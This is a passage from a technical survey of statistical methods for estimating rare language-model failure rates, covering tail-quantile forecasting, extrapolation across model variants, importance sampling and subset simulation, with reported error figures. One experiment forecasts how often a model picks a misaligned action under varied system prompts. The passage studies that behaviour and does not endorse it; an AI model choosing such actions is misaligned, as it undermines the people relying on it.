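For the quantile q, −log q shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If, in 1,000 evaluation queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at least 0.001, then −log q is multiplied by 0.75, falling from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases in n take it to 3.89, so the forecast probability for the worst query in 100,000 is 0.02. If the second measurement had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast would be 0.06.

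Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The forecasts improved with larger evaluation sets, and 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

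The forecasts fell below the observed maximum 34% of the time, and Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. The right comparison for a quantile is 63%, because the largest of n draws exceeds the true 1/n quantile with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.63. The forecasts therefore tend to overstate the risk more than the paper suggests, which is safer than understating it.

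Most of these probabilities are proxies. To avoid sampling many replies, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular sentence, or of one keyword within it. This probability is exact, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, noise in the per-query averages raises the highest observed rates in both the evaluation set and the larger set used to check it, so comparing the two sets cannot reveal that bias.

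In another experiment, a model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, under up to 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no evaluation prompt had raised that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful.

The method uses no proposal or weights, so a poorly chosen proposal cannot distort its forecast. It assumes that the ten highest scores belong to the same tail as the higher scores not yet observed. If a separate kind of dangerous query makes up one in 50,000 queries, a set of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none, and the line fitted to the other scores will not account for it. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the evaluation distribution, and note that adversaries may adapt. They tested extrapolation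 over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for a billion queries is still untested.

### Weighting and extrapolating from the same runs

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate in a different direction, from versions of a model that fail often to the version of interest. Number these versions by α, and let P(α) be the failure rate of version α. They run 1,024 labelled tests at one α where failures are common, and compute two estimates from the same failures. One is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate. The other extends a straight line through log P(α), whose slope also comes from the failures:

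slope = the average, over failing replies y, of the derivative of log p_α(y) with respect to α,

where p_α(y) is the probability of reply y under version α. To see why, write P(α) as the sum of p_α(y) over all failing replies. The derivative of each term is p_α(y) times the derivative of log p_α(y). Dividing by P(α) turns the sum into an average over failing replies.

The weighted estimate can fail if coverage of the target's failures is poor. The extrapolated estimate converges to the rate that the straight line predicts at the target, which is the true rate only if log P(α) is straight. If it isn't, more runs don't remove the error. Errors in the slope also matter more the farther away the target is. In the leading example, the target was 5.5 units of α away, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

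The extrapolated estimates fell within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, at rates down to a few in 100,000. All the targets involved code written by fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. Each direct count included at least five failures. With only five, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 times the count's estimate, so some of the disagreement comes from error in the direct counts. A parser or an executable test determined what counted as a failure, which removes the uncertainty of an automated judge.

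For 29 of the targets, the task was to complete a short expression that could go wrong in essentially one way. Weighting did best on these targets. With a proposal chosen using labelled pilot runs, its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation. Weighting needed about 56,000 labelled runs in total, while extrapolation needed 14,000 labelled and 36,000 unlabelled runs, so extrapolation mostly saved labelling.

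The other 12 targets were whole function bodies, which could fail in several ways. The table shows six of them. Coverage is the share of direct-run failures whose program also appeared among the failures in the 1,024 test runs.

| Coverage | Direct failure rate | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Weighted ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.00010 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
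| 90% | 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.00019 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 0.0072 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the weighted estimate is almost 80 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% bootstrap interval is still 50 times too low, because the bootstrap reuses only the failures in the batch. The second row shows an overestimate, which occurs when the batch happens to include a rare failure with a very large weight. Extrapolation was the most accurate method for all five targets with coverage below 90%, and weighting was the most accurate for the other seven.

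This is the clearest test of the coverage assumption on a language model, but it required the direct runs that these methods are meant to replace. Without those runs, an evaluator can't measure the coverage and choose accordingly. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because both are far too low in the third row.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, fit a similar line to labelled runs at several values of α. They report that this method clearly outperformed importance sampling on natural prompts written to provoke failures. Replies to such prompts can fail in many ways, so poor coverage may also explain this result.

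### Events as rare as one in a billion

Direct counts cannot check an estimate of 10⁻⁹, since a standard error of 10% would take about 10¹¹ runs. Yang and colleagues got around this by choosing events whose probability they could compute in another way. For the event that a given word v, represented by one token, appears somewhere in a text of L tokens,

probability = E[Σ p(v | text before position i) · 1{v has not yet appeared}],

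where the sum runs over positions i = 1, …, L and the texts come from the unaltered model. Each term is the chance that v first appears at position i. Every run adds a positive amount even if the word never appears, so the average settles quickly. For the rarest events, the reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

The weighted estimates used only whether the event happened, not this formula, as an evaluator's estimates would have to for a general failure. For each word, Yang and colleagues fitted a proposal over 300 rounds using 38,400 runs, then froze it and drew new, independent runs for the estimate.

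The error measure was the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(estimate/truth)| over repeated estimates, with an estimate of zero given an infinite error. The usual squared relative error is misleading here because an estimate that is far too low adds at most 1 to it, while one that is ten times too high adds 81. As a result, for one word with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the proposal with the worst underestimates appeared to improve the estimate most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a family of loss functions whose expected value is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability.

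The study covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 weighted runs were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed 92 million runs. Including the compute used to fit the proposal, the weighted method took about 950 times less compute than plain sampling. With only 128 runs per estimate, the error for words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude.

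Estimating a probability to within a factor of ten is a loose standard. Plain sampling meets it with about 3/p runs, enough for a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. For a quantile at u = 10⁻⁸, a tenfold error in the probability causes an error of about 12% if the score is exponential, but a tenfold error if it is Pareto with a = 1.

Fitting a proposal can take more computation than it saves when the event isn't very rare. When the event was three words appearing in a given order, with probability 0.0001, the whole procedure took more than twice as much computation as plain sampling. For a rarer sequence, with probability about one in a million, it took 1/35 as much. The savings were smaller for events that allowed the words in any order, because the proposal had to cover every order.

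One group of events used a graded score, the probability of profanity according to a simple classifier. For 10-token texts from GPT-2 Small and a cutoff of 0.999, plain sampling needed 34,858 runs to meet the factor-of-ten standard, while the weighted method needed 64 once the proposal was ready. By the 3/p rule, the plain-sampling count implies that the probability of exceeding the cutoff is about 0.000086, so 0.999 is roughly the tail quantile of the classifier's score at u = 0.000086.

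Dorman and colleagues try to estimate the whole distribution of a graded score, from which an evaluator could read any quantile. They sample replies with a Markov chain that repeatedly edits a completion and accepts or rejects each edit. Yang and colleagues tested this method on the word events, using 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. It estimated the more common events accurately but never produced one with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

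Yang and colleagues show that importance sampling can work at a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a real language model, at least when the evaluator has a good signal for steering the sampling. When the target is a word, an obvious signal is that word's probability at each position. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, the evaluator has to find a signal that is high for all the important ways the failure can happen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the signal misses one of them, the weight diagnostics may not reveal it.

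### Severity over a defined distribution of prompts

When the prompt is random, the evaluator needs a distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues construct one by drawing a random vector from a normal distribution and converting it into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. Anyone can reproduce this distribution without access to the internals of the model under test. The hazard score is either the length of the reply in tokens or a measure of repetition between 0 and 1. They tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones.

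Subset simulation has been used to estimate the probability that a reply reaches 20,000 tokens, or a repetition score of 0.99. Each stage keeps a tenth of the cases, so each intermediate threshold estimates a tail quantile. The table gives reply lengths for four models under the same prompt distribution.

| Model | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.001 | Probability of 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
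| Qwen3-14B | 330 | 562 | at least 20,000 | 0.0039 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2,035 | 3,652 | at least 20,000 | 0.0013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 878 | 1,719 | 8,118 | 0.00034 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 3,706 | at least 20,000 | at least 20,000 | 0.013 |

For Qwen3-14B, the quantile rises from 562 tokens at u = 0.01 to at least 20,000 at u = 0.0039. Few replies have lengths in between, so the distribution function is nearly flat there, and flat stretches make a single quantile estimate unstable. The two commercial models did not use greedy decoding, so their numbers reflect randomness in both the prompts and the replies.

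The low figure of 200 evaluations comes from 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. They stopped there because at least 20 of the first 200 prompts had already produced the behaviour, so their results are plain-sampling estimates of common events. Tests of rarer behaviours took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. Even if all the cases within each stage were independent, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table would have a relative standard error of about 17%.

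Eshra and colleagues repeated the procedure five times in each of four settings, and the averages fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by that check. They also warn that ties, such as replies of the same length, can bias the estimate at each stage, and they don't correct for this.

None of these probabilities is a deployment rate, as Eshra and colleagues say. Changing the surrogate changes P, and therefore the probability. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.545 with the model as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The prompts also differ from what people type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Importance weights could not convert the results into deployment rates, even if the deployment distribution were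 known, because every prompt here has exactly 40 surrogate tokens and real prompts of any other length have probability zero under P.
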